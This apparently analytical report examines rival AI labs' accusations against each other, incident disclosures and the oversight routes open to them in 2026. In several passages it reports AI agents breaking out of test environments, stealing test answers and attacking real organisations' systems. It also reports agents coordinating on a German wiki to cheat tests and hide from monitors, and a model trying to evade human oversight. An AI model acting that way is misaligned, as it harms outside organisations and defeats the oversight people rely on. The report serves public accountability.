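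Both men had interests at stake. Anthropic had just lost its largest government customer to OpenAI, and Amodei was writing to engineers OpenAI might have liked to hire. OpenAI wanted the contract but didn't want to alienate its own staff. Altman had also said publicly that the Pentagon should offer every lab the same terms and shouldn't label Anthropic a risk, which fits poorly with Amodei's description of him. On 5 March Amodei apologised for the memo's tone and called it an out-of-date assessment, but he didn't withdraw its specific criticisms of the contract.

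### Did Anthropic inflate its revenue?

In a leaked memo in April 2026, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic had an "inflated" run rate and used accounting that made its revenue "look bigger than it is", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft*. A run rate projects a company's recent sales over a full year. Fortune (2026) reported that Dresser put the excess at about $8 billion.

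The dispute was over sales through cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offer AI models to their own customers and keep part of the price. Suppose that a customer pays $100 to use a model through one of them, which keeps $20, and that the lab spends another $70 to provide the service. Apart from the $100 sale, these figures are invented. The lab can record the sale in two ways:

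| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud company's share, recorded as an expense | $20 | None |
| Other costs | $70 | $70 |
| Profit | $10 | $10 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 10% | 12.5% |

A lab can report a sale made through a partner gross, counting the customer's full payment as revenue, or net, counting only its own share. Its profit is the same either way, but gross reporting makes it look bigger and net reporting makes it look more profitable for its size. Under US accounting rules, a company reports gross if it is the principal, which means it controls the service and is responsible for delivering it, and net if it is only an agent. Anthropic sees itself as the principal, while OpenAI reports only its own share of certain partner sales. *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* reports that Francine McKenna, an accounting professor,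 told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

Dresser was therefore right that the two headline figures weren't comparable, but using a permitted method isn't inflating revenue. Her $8 billion figure mattered because subtracting it would have cut Anthropic's reported run rate from $30 billion to $22 billion, just behind OpenAI's $24 billion, as Gizmodo pointed out.

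Anthropic had no immediate comment, but its October prospectus allowed a partial check. Revenue was $4.731 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.555 billion in the second, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). That averages about $1.6 billion a month in the first quarter and $3.9 billion in the second. A $30 billion annual run rate is $2.5 billion a month, which is plausible for early April. The filing therefore gives no sign that Anthropic exaggerated its sales under its own method.

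The filing also showed that more than 40% of revenue came through the three cloud companies' marketplaces. It didn't disclose how much Anthropic paid each company, an omission Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) criticized in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. Even so, the share makes Dresser's figure look too high. If 40% of the $30 billion, or $12 billion, came through the cloud companies, they would have had to keep two-thirds of it for net reporting to lower the total by $8 billion.

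A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would reduce its revenue by only 6% to 10%. On $30 billion, that is a reduction of $1.8 billion to $3 billion, which would leave Anthropic with at least $27 billion, still ahead of OpenAI. The source was anonymous and may have wanted to help Anthropic, and the partners' share of sales could have been different in April. Still, Dresser's correction was probably at least twice as large as it should have been.

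OpenAI later gave investors a gross figure of its own. In September 2026 the press reported that its annualised revenue was $70 billion. The *Financial Times* then saw documents putting it at close to $50 billion. *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, in Hürriyet Daily News, described this as $20 billion less than investors "had been led to believe". Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that OpenAI had "grossed up" the number because investors wanted a figure they could compare with Anthropic's. The investors' request was reasonable, but the gross figure exposed OpenAI to much the same criticism it had made of Anthropic.

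The September figures also complicate the April ranking, because gross reporting raised OpenAI's revenue by 40%. The same increase in April would have taken its revenue from $24 billion to about $34 billion, more than Anthropic's $30 billion. On net figures, Anthropic was probably ahead. Dresser was right that there was a problem with comparing the two companies, but her correction happened to favour her own.

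The method also affects other measures that investors use. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter. A 6% to 10% cut in revenue would lower that to between $1.87 and $1.96, which wouldn't change investors' view of the business. Anthropic kept its method, and the dispute didn't concern safety. Dresser did touch on safety elsewhere in the memo, accusing Anthropic of building its story on "fear" and "restriction", but this was a complaint about tone, which no filing could settle.

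### "Fear-based marketing"

Later that month, Altman made a similar complaint on a podcast, calling Anthropic's rollout of its Mythos model "fear-based marketing". Anthropic had announced Mythos on 7 April, describing it as too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It offered access to a few dozen organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Altman compared this to announcing that you have built a bomb and then selling people a shelter for $100 million, though he granted that some of the safety concerns were real.

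His remark combined a claim about motive with a hint that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger. Outsiders could test only the second.

The UK's AI Security Institute published its results within a week of the announcement. Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts, averaging 22 steps across all ten. No earlier model had ever completed the attack, and the next best, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The institute cautioned that nobody was defending the simulated network, so the results didn't show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company.

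Mozilla said one new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. Mozilla had early access to the model and wasn't a neutral tester, but, as with Project Zero's reports, the fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real.

Some evidence also supported Altman. AISLE, a start-up that sells its own AI security tools, gave small, cheap models the sections of code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. All eight models spotted the most prominent flaw, which suggests that attackers didn't need Mythos for every part of the job. But AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, and finding those few lines among millions is much of the job.

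The comparison with a $100 million shelter was inaccurate, because Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos. After that, though, they would pay five times the price of Opus 4.6. The restricted launch also made Mythos seem valuable and gave Anthropic closer ties to some of the world's largest companies. Anthropic could have both believed its warning and expected to profit from it, so evidence of profit doesn't settle whether the warning was sincere.

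OpenAI soon restricted models of its own. In late April, it began offering a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 only to approved defenders. In August, it slowed the release of a model called Astra because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. At that level, a model could find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

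The delay had a commercial cost for OpenAI, so it is better evidence of real concern than a warning would have been. But OpenAI may have had other motives. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. Astra also came four months after Altman's remark. It shows that OpenAI had come to see such dangers as credible by August, but not that Anthropic had described Mythos accurately in April. The British tests are better evidence on that question.

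By then the two labs had nearly swapped positions. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The labs had different models and safeguards, so neither was necessarily being inconsistent. But someone who had relied on Altman's remark in April to judge which lab exaggerated the dangers would have had trouble predicting which one would slow down.

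### Copied models

The US labs have also accused Chinese competitors of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

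Here the accuser holds most of the evidence, which is unusual for accusations between rivals. Anthropic can see which accounts sent which questions. It said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, details of the requests and information from other companies, but it didn't publish records that would let outsiders repeat the tracing. A government agency or an auditor under a confidentiality agreement could examine those records.

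Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, or around 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Headlines that led with DeepSeek therefore gave a poor idea of who had allegedly done most of the copying, although even a small number of targeted questions can be useful to a company copying a model.

DeepSeek had answered part of the earlier charge in a *Nature* paper in September 2025. It said it hadn't deliberately trained its R1 model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it had collected for an underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. That plausibly explains some resemblance between the models, since such text is common online. It doesn't address Anthropic's later claim about fraudulent accounts, which remains unresolved in public.

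Anthropic argued that distilled models could lack the original's safeguards, and it cited the findings as a reason to tighten controls on exports of advanced chips to China. It had long supported those controls, which would also hold back its competitors. Critics replied that the US labs had themselves trained on other people's writing without permission. That is a fair point about double standards, but it doesn't address who opened the accounts. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about suspected copying through the Frontier Model Forum, so these accusations led to more practical cooperation than most, though only among the accusers.

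### Untested trustees and a charge of lying

In June 2026 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said that Anthropic's governance system was untested. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and are supposed to keep it to its mission. Achiam's point was easy to check and not especially new, but it was relevant to investors, who were about to be offered shares in a company that relied on the trust.

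Four months later, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave some of the details. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters put to shareholders, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

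Anthropic can point out that few companies give people without shares any say over the board, and that its filing openly calls the structure "novel". Achiam's remark still holds, because the trustees and founders have not had a public clash that would show who prevails. OpenAI's structure faced such a test in 2023, when its board fired Altman and had to take him back within days. Achiam, an OpenAI employee, had seen at first hand how such a structure can fail.

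In September 2026, the chief executive of Domyn made the broadest accusation, that both OpenAI and Anthropic lie about safety. Domyn is an Italian company that builds AI models for banks and other regulated businesses. It competes with both labs for customers, and a smaller company gains attention by attacking two famous ones at once. Outsiders can't check a charge like this until someone ties it to a particular statement, explains what is false about it and shows that the lab knew. The labs' system cards and frameworks contain hundreds of statements specific enough to check this way.

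### How far the cases can be trusted

These cases are few, and they are known because the press covered them. Reporters are more likely to cover a leaked memo in which one famous chief executive calls another a liar than a researcher's dry complaint about how a lab ran a test. Accurate but dull criticism may therefore be more common than these cases suggest, and so may false accusations that nobody thought worth repeating. If one lab privately warns another about a fault and the other fixes it, the public may never find out.

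Even a random sample of this size would show little about how often labs' accusations are right. If three of seven randomly chosen accusations had held up, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 82%. The table lists claims from the same speaker separately when the evidence for them differs.

| Accusation | Could outsiders check it? | Was it new? | What later evidence suggests | What changed |
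|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI released Grok 4 without a system card | Yes, immediately | No | Confirmed | xAI published a weak card about five weeks later, possibly for other reasons |
| xAI did no safety testing before the launch | Only with xAI's records | It would have been | Doubtful; xAI later published some test results | Nothing beyond the card |
| OpenAI's protections in its Pentagon deal were "safety theater" | Partly; much is classified | Partly | Supported on the surveillance wording, otherwise unresolved | OpenAI had tightened the wording before the memo leaked |
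| Anthropic's run rate was about $8 billion too high | Partly, once it filed its prospectus | The figure was | Right that the methods differed, probably wrong on the amount | Anthropic kept its method; OpenAI later gave investors a gross figure |
| Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were "fear-based marketing" | The danger, yes; the motive, no | No | Tests support much of the warning; the motive is unresolved | No known change at Anthropic; OpenAI restricted its own models |
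| Chinese labs copied Claude through fraudulent accounts | Only with Anthropic's records | Yes | Unresolved in public | US labs shared information about copying |
| Anthropic's governance is untested | Yes | No | Still true | No known change |
| OpenAI and Anthropic lie about safety | Not without a specific statement | No | Unresolved | No known change |

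## What do rivals leave unsaid, and what harm can their attacks do?

A lab that learns of a serious problem at another lab may have good commercial reasons to keep quiet, so public accusations can omit problems that competitors know about. A rival's silence is reassuring only if that rival usually speaks up when it knows of a problem.

### Reasons to hold back

One reason a lab may not criticise a rival's problem is that it has the same problem. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed these bans between 2024 and 2026. The reviewers flagged the industry's turn to defence work as an emerging risk. OpenAI and Anthropic fought in public over the terms of a Pentagon contract, but neither could easily object to military work as such.

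An accusation can also bring regulation on every lab, which gives a lab a reason to stay quiet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that exposing a dangerous failure at a competitor would win a lab $200 million in new business but create a 10% chance of a rule that cost each lab $3 billion. The expected cost would be $300 million, so the lab would do better to say nothing. In a real case, reporters revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website, and members of the European Parliament urged the EU's AI Office to "use its new powers" instead of letting companies report on themselves (Benton, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*). Those powers also cover OpenAI's competitors. This reason for silence is weaker for a lab that wants more regulation, as several say they do.

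Labs can also retaliate against a rival by cutting off its access to their products, because their engineers use each other's tools. In January 2026 Elon Musk complained that Anthropic had cut off xAI's engineers from Claude's newest coding features. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was punishing him for his criticism, but a lab thinking of criticizing a supplier would have to consider that the supplier might retaliate this way.

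### Musk and his biggest customer

The clearest test of whether business ties quieten a critic began in May 2026, when Anthropic rented all of the Colossus 1 data centre. *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (Axios, 2026) reports that the site has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and that xAI had built more capacity there than Grok's users needed. SpaceX, which owns xAI, said in its prospectus that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). The payments would total roughly $45 billion over three years.

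The sums later grew. *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filings put its possible spending with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion by 2029, though the actual amount could be much lower. By late November, SpaceX was earning more than half its money from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

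Before the deal, Musk had attacked Anthropic for months. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 listed his remarks in *我看错了Anthropic！骂了大半年，马斯克突然改口* (2026). In September 2025 he said that Anthropic could never win. In January he joked that its name destined it to become misanthropic. In February, after it raised $30 billion, he accused it of large-scale theft of training data and of hating Western civilisation. In March he asked whether any company was more hypocritical.

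On the day the deal became public, Musk wrote that he had spent time with Anthropic's team and "no one set off my evil detector", according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. In July he said he had been "clearly wrong about Anthropic" and called it the leader in AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). By November Anthropic was SpaceX's biggest customer, but Musk was mocking it again, this time for possibly building the superintelligence it fears, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026).

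Musk's tone clearly changed around the deal, but the money may not be the only reason. Anthropic had released stronger models by July, which gave him grounds to revise his forecast. He was also suing OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. And SpaceX was about to sell shares, so it helped to have a famous AI customer that Musk wasn't publicly attacking. In *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026), analysts said the deal was all about the coming prospectus and had little to do with Anthropic as a company.

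The public lost little safety information when Musk softened towards Anthropic, because his earlier attacks were mostly general disparagement and the listed ones didn't concern how Anthropic tested its models. It would be more worrying if a rival held back safety criticism and nobody noticed. An Anthropic researcher who wanted to criticise xAI's safety work in mid-2026, as Samuel Marks had done a year earlier, would have had to criticise a supplier that could withdraw much of Anthropic's computing power within three months.

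Musk also wrote that SpaceX could reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg found it unclear whether the contract includes such a clause. If it does, a competitor has the power to force a correction, which accusers usually lack, but also a strong financial reason not to use it. The agreements were still in force in November, months after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems.

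### Who exposed the summer's incidents

In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face noticed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages, used it to get online, and then stole the answers to the test from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI said its security team had also noticed the unusual activity.

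No rival is known to have found the breach. Within days, though, AI executives were demanding more details, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists the company was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI added seven points to its account on 28 July, when Hugging Face published a much longer report. Fortune (2026) described the pressure as coming from security researchers, executives and nearly everyone else in AI, so it's hard to say how much came from competing labs.

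OpenAI's disclosure had a larger effect on Anthropic than any known accusation between the two. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, as it explained on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Claude had been told in the test prompts that it had no internet access, but the machines provided by an outside testing company, Irregular, were connected to it.

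In one incident, Claude took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third, so the public might never have known about the incidents without the search.

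Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report and urged other labs to check their own records. It also argued that its own case was quite different, because Claude had used an open connection instead of breaking out, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. That comparison favours Anthropic, but its own account gives sceptics some grounds to doubt it, because in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on attacking.

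In early August Meta became the third lab to disclose such a breach, according to Nolan (2026). Its Muse Spark 1.1 model had also gained internet access through a mistake by Irregular. Meta may have been following Anthropic's example, or Irregular's own investigation may have uncovered the problem. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* relays a CNBC report that Irregular was involved in OpenAI's incident too, although OpenAI's account describes an internal test and doesn't mention the company. Whether or not Irregular was involved in that incident, a lab that had attacked OpenAI for careless testing in July might soon have had to explain its own careless testing.

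OpenAI had another incident that it didn't disclose. After the Hugging Face breach, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader, searched the internet for stray AI agents. They asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, which kinds of website an agent could write to by sending a request normally used only for reading. Kimi's suggestions included early wikis, according to Willison.

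On DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, Von Arx and Byrd found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. The agents used the site as a message board to share ways to cheat on tests and hide from human monitors. About half had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that, according to two people familiar with the matter, OpenAI had known for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story on 4 September.

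Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that, five days later, six sets of independent investigators had found more than 10 other affected sites. Many of the investigators matched text from the German wiki to identical text elsewhere. A software developer working alone found at least 10 sites. Any frontier lab could have run these searches with more staff and computing power, but the investigators Reuters named didn't include a rival lab.

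| What came out in summer 2026 | Who brought it out | Known role of rivals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | None in finding it; some may have pressed for details |
| Claude models broke into three organisations | Anthropic, from its own records | OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search |
| A Meta model broke into another company | Meta | Earlier disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic may have helped |
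| OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki | Nonprofit researchers, insiders and Reuters | None |
| The agents used more than 10 other sites | Independent investigators and Reuters | None |

Labs therefore helped expose each other's problems, but mainly by disclosing similar problems of their own. Once OpenAI had disclosed its breach, Anthropic had reason to look for a similar one, and hiding what it found would have been riskier. An accusation from Anthropic might have made OpenAI defensive without leading anyone to search 141,006 test runs.

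### What other sources brought out

Employees and journalists have exposed conduct that rivals couldn't see. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing people who knew about the testing, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. That August Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. In response, Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and quickly removed the passages.

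Journalists have even caught problems that a rival had a direct interest in exposing. When OpenAI launched its Astra model in September 2026, it changed the published test scores several times within hours. Forlini (2026) compared earlier versions of the page and reported in *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic* that some of the new numbers were better for Astra or worse for Anthropic's models. Anthropic had the expertise and motive to spot the changes, but a reporter publicised them. OpenAI said such changes were routine and that some of Astra's scores had fallen.

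On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two labs were "gambling with our lives" and cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Coxon gave up a job to criticise both labs, so he sacrificed more than an executive does by criticising a competitor. But outsiders can't check his broad judgement as they could check the edits on DseWiki. His account is most useful as evidence of what some people inside the labs believe.

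Government testers add evidence that doesn't depend on labs admitting their own problems. In UK government tests, both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions on the public internet, according to SoftwareReviews' *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Neither lab could use that result against the other without drawing attention to its own model's behaviour.

Nonprofits don't compete for the labs' customers, but they may have their own reasons to hold back criticism. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face breach. It gave them a few days at its offices and limited their review to roughly the week of the breach (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said such groups must stay on good terms with a lab to keep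 their access.

Some facts have come only from rivals, such as the accounts that Anthropic accused of copying Claude, the results of the 2025 cross-evaluation, and the contract wording that Amodei said the Pentagon had wanted to drop. In each case the lab had first-hand knowledge as a supplier, an invited tester or a party to the negotiations. Employees, reporters and outside researchers exposed much more in the summer of 2026 alone.

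### Candour as ammunition

Competitors can quote a candid system card against the lab that published it. Suppose one lab tests its model thoroughly and publishes nine faults, while another barely tests and publishes the three it finds. A competitor could truthfully tell customers that the first lab admitted to three times as many faults as the second, even though the first lab's model may be safer. If labs expect this, they have a reason to test less or describe their results vaguely.

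Press coverage, like a rival's attack, can put a lab at a disadvantage for finding and disclosing a problem. In its launch material for Astra, OpenAI conceded that the model sometimes tries to evade human oversight. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*, made this admission the main point of the story, rightly, because readers needed to know it. But a lab that had never looked for the same behaviour would have avoided the headline.

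There is some evidence that bad publicity discourages candour. OpenAI kept the German incident quiet while its executives were dealing with the fallout from the Hugging Face breach, according to Reuters' sources. OpenAI's own explanation was that the incident resembled others it had disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. Even if the sources are right, the fallout came from legislators, journalists and security researchers as well as from the AI industry.

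Other evidence suggests that labs sometimes disclose damaging facts even when rivals could use them in an attack. Anthropic had seen the reaction to OpenAI's disclosure before it published its own, and it still included the damaging detail about Opus 4.7. OpenAI made its admission about Astra six weeks after the Hugging Face announcement. Both companies were preparing to sell shares at the time and may have feared that a leak would do more damage than disclosure. This seems particularly plausible for Anthropic, which had already told two of the affected organisations.

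The effect probably depends on what the rival attacks. Complaints that xAI had published no model card for Grok 4 gave the company a reason to publish one. If a competitor mocks the worst result in a detailed card, labs have a reason to leave such results out of future cards. None of the known cases shows that a rival's attack made a lab less candid, but a result that a lab never published would be hard to find.

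### Warnings that people stop believing

When Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" in April 2026, he also gave people a reason to doubt OpenAI's warnings, since OpenAI sells AI models and warns about them too. A customer who decides that labs exaggerate danger for profit may discount both companies' warnings, much as some painkiller buyers stopped buying any brand after one attacked another.

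Three months later, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face by exploiting previously unknown flaws in real systems. Anyone who had taken Altman's remark as a reason to ignore warnings about AI hacking would have been badly prepared. Even then, few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the breach implied, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Its author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Coxon evidently expected the same suspicion in September, because he added that his colleagues' fears were "not a marketing stunt".

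It is much harder to show that rivals' attacks caused this scepticism. That month President Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax", but he had political and economic reasons to oppose regulation whatever Altman said. People also have good reason to be wary of a company that warns about its own product, even if its competitors say nothing. According to Claims Journal, Altman and Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's September essay calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems. This partly undid the damage, because an endorsement from two people who had publicly accused Amodei's company of hypocrisy or scaremongering should carry more weight than one from his allies.

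### Can labs feud and still cooperate?

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, argued in April 2026 that hostility between the labs could hinder joint safety work. This is plausible because labs have to share access and technical details to test each other's models properly, and a company that expects to see its weaknesses in a competitor's advertisement will share less. OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned their planned testing agreement in 2026, though the reason isn't known.

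But the feud didn't stop them from cooperating when the danger became more concrete. More than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a joint letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google had been going on for several weeks by mid-September, and he saw no need for an antitrust waiver. If he was right about the timing, the talks began after the summer's breaches, and those breaches may have mattered more than whether the executives liked each other.

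Lehane cited airlines as a precedent for companies that help each other on safety. US airlines share safety data, but a regulator oversees them and independent investigators publish reports on their crashes. Three AI labs meeting in private would have no such regulator or investigators. They might agree on better tests, or they might find it convenient to describe their failures in the same mild terms and avoid explaining each other's failures. The nuclear operators' institute shows that private criticism can be frank, but the public may learn nothing from it.

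Open rivalry may be safer than that kind of agreement, even if much of the criticism is uninformative. It left researchers at rival labs free to complain about Grok 4's missing system card, though it didn't expose the German incident. Labs could share what they learn and still criticize each other. Anthropic did both in July, when it praised OpenAI for disclosing its breach, searched its own records for the same problem, and then argued publicly that its failures were less serious than OpenAI's.

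## What rules would make rivals' accusations useful to AI overseers?

A lab that wanted a rival to answer an accusation could take it to an authority. As of December 2026, several authorities would accept it, but lawmakers didn't design any of these routes for disputes between frontier labs.

### Where a lab can take a complaint today

The European Union has the most formal routes. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Makers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). But only a "downstream provider", a company that builds an AI system on a general-purpose model, can formally complain that a model's maker has broken these rules.

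It is unclear whether a rival lab counts as a downstream provider. The legal definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions*, includes companies that build on their own models. OpenAI builds ChatGPT on its own models, so it could claim to qualify and complain about Anthropic. But the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* describes the channel as being for companies whose product contains a model "from another provider". Microsoft develops its own models but also builds products on OpenAI's, so it would have a stronger claim to use the channel against OpenAI.

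A second EU channel is open to anyone, and complainants don't appear to need a personal stake, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Decoded*. The channel covers complaints about finished products, including a model maker's own chatbots, but not complaints under the rules for the underlying models. A lab could use it to complain that a competitor's chatbot doesn't tell people they are talking to a machine, but not that the competitor skipped a safety evaluation.

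Both channels require complainants to give their names. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the accused company can read the file when it defends itself, which may deter a company that depends on the accused for its models. A third channel accepts anonymous reports, but only from people with a professional connection to the accused company. The AI Office can also open an investigation on its own initiative, so a rival could write to it directly, though it might not act.

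California's SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by a lab losing control of a model. For other breaches, a rival can only write to the state's attorney general, the only one who can sue. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on labs from 1 January 2027 and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

The FTC can act against a lab's deceptive claims about its own testing. According to CBS News, the agency confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. A competitor could hardly have obtained such documents without a lawsuit.

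The SEC accepts tips from anyone about false statements to investors. The law against securities fraud also covers private share sales, so it applies to OpenAI, which isn't publicly listed. The SEC pays individuals 10% to 30% of the penalties if their information leads to a large enough case, but a company can't collect the reward.

| Route | Can a rival lab use it? | What the authority can obtain | What the public learns |
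|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for models | Formally, only as a downstream provider | Documents and access to the model | Complaints are confidential, with no promise of a published finding |
| EU rules for AI products | Yes | Documents and inspections | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Yes for incidents; otherwise by writing to the attorney general | Evidence through a lawsuit | Any lawsuit, and an anonymised yearly summary of incidents from 2027 |
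| New York's RAISE Act | From 2027, by writing to the attorney general | Evidence through a lawsuit | Any lawsuit |
| FTC | Yes, as an informal tip | Documents and testimony | Lawsuits and settlements; investigations usually stay private |
| SEC | Yes, as an informal tip | Documents and testimony | Lawsuits and settlements; investigations usually stay private |

California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth more than $1 trillion. The EU can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or $1.2 billion for a lab with $40 billion in revenue.

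### Duties that outsiders can read

A rival can prove that a lab wrongly left something out of a system card only if a rule or a promise required the lab to include it. SB 53 requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its safety framework, and their results. The developer must also follow the framework and not make materially misleading statements about doing so.

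But each lab writes its own framework. If a lab promises to run a particular test before every release, a competitor can check whether the card reports it, but a promise of "appropriate evaluations" leaves little to check. A lab that expects complaints therefore has a reason to make vaguer promises, so a complaint procedure on its own could make the frameworks worse.

Common disclosure rules would remove much of this incentive. A regulator could give every large lab the same list of tests and require the lab to report when it ran each one, on which version of the model, with how many attempts and with what result. A lab that hadn't run a test would have to write "not run", so it couldn't hide the omission by staying silent, and an inspector could prove that a false entry was a lie.

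Some existing rules are of little use to rivals because outsiders can't see the documents they would need to show that a lab has broken them. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice send their full model reports to the AI Office but are allowed to publish just a summary. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), leading US labs agreed in August 2026 to a voluntary framework for government reviews of frontier models, but the administration decided not to publish it.

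The secrecy also favours large companies. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. In September, a coalition of advocates asked President Trump to release the text (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

### Auditors and the White House Accord

Someone still has to check whether the entries are true. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors do this, with access to staff, models, training processes and records of decisions. They describe four levels of assurance, with auditors relying more on what the company tells them at the lower levels. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

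Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading labs. An auditor at that level could probably catch a lab that had never run a promised test, but might miss one that had carefully forged the results. They also want auditors to do extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents. A well-documented complaint from a rival could also trigger a review.

Auditors who depend on the labs for work may be reluctant to report bad news. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, so that labs can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between labs and audit firms. They also suggest that auditors give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publish a version without sensitive details.

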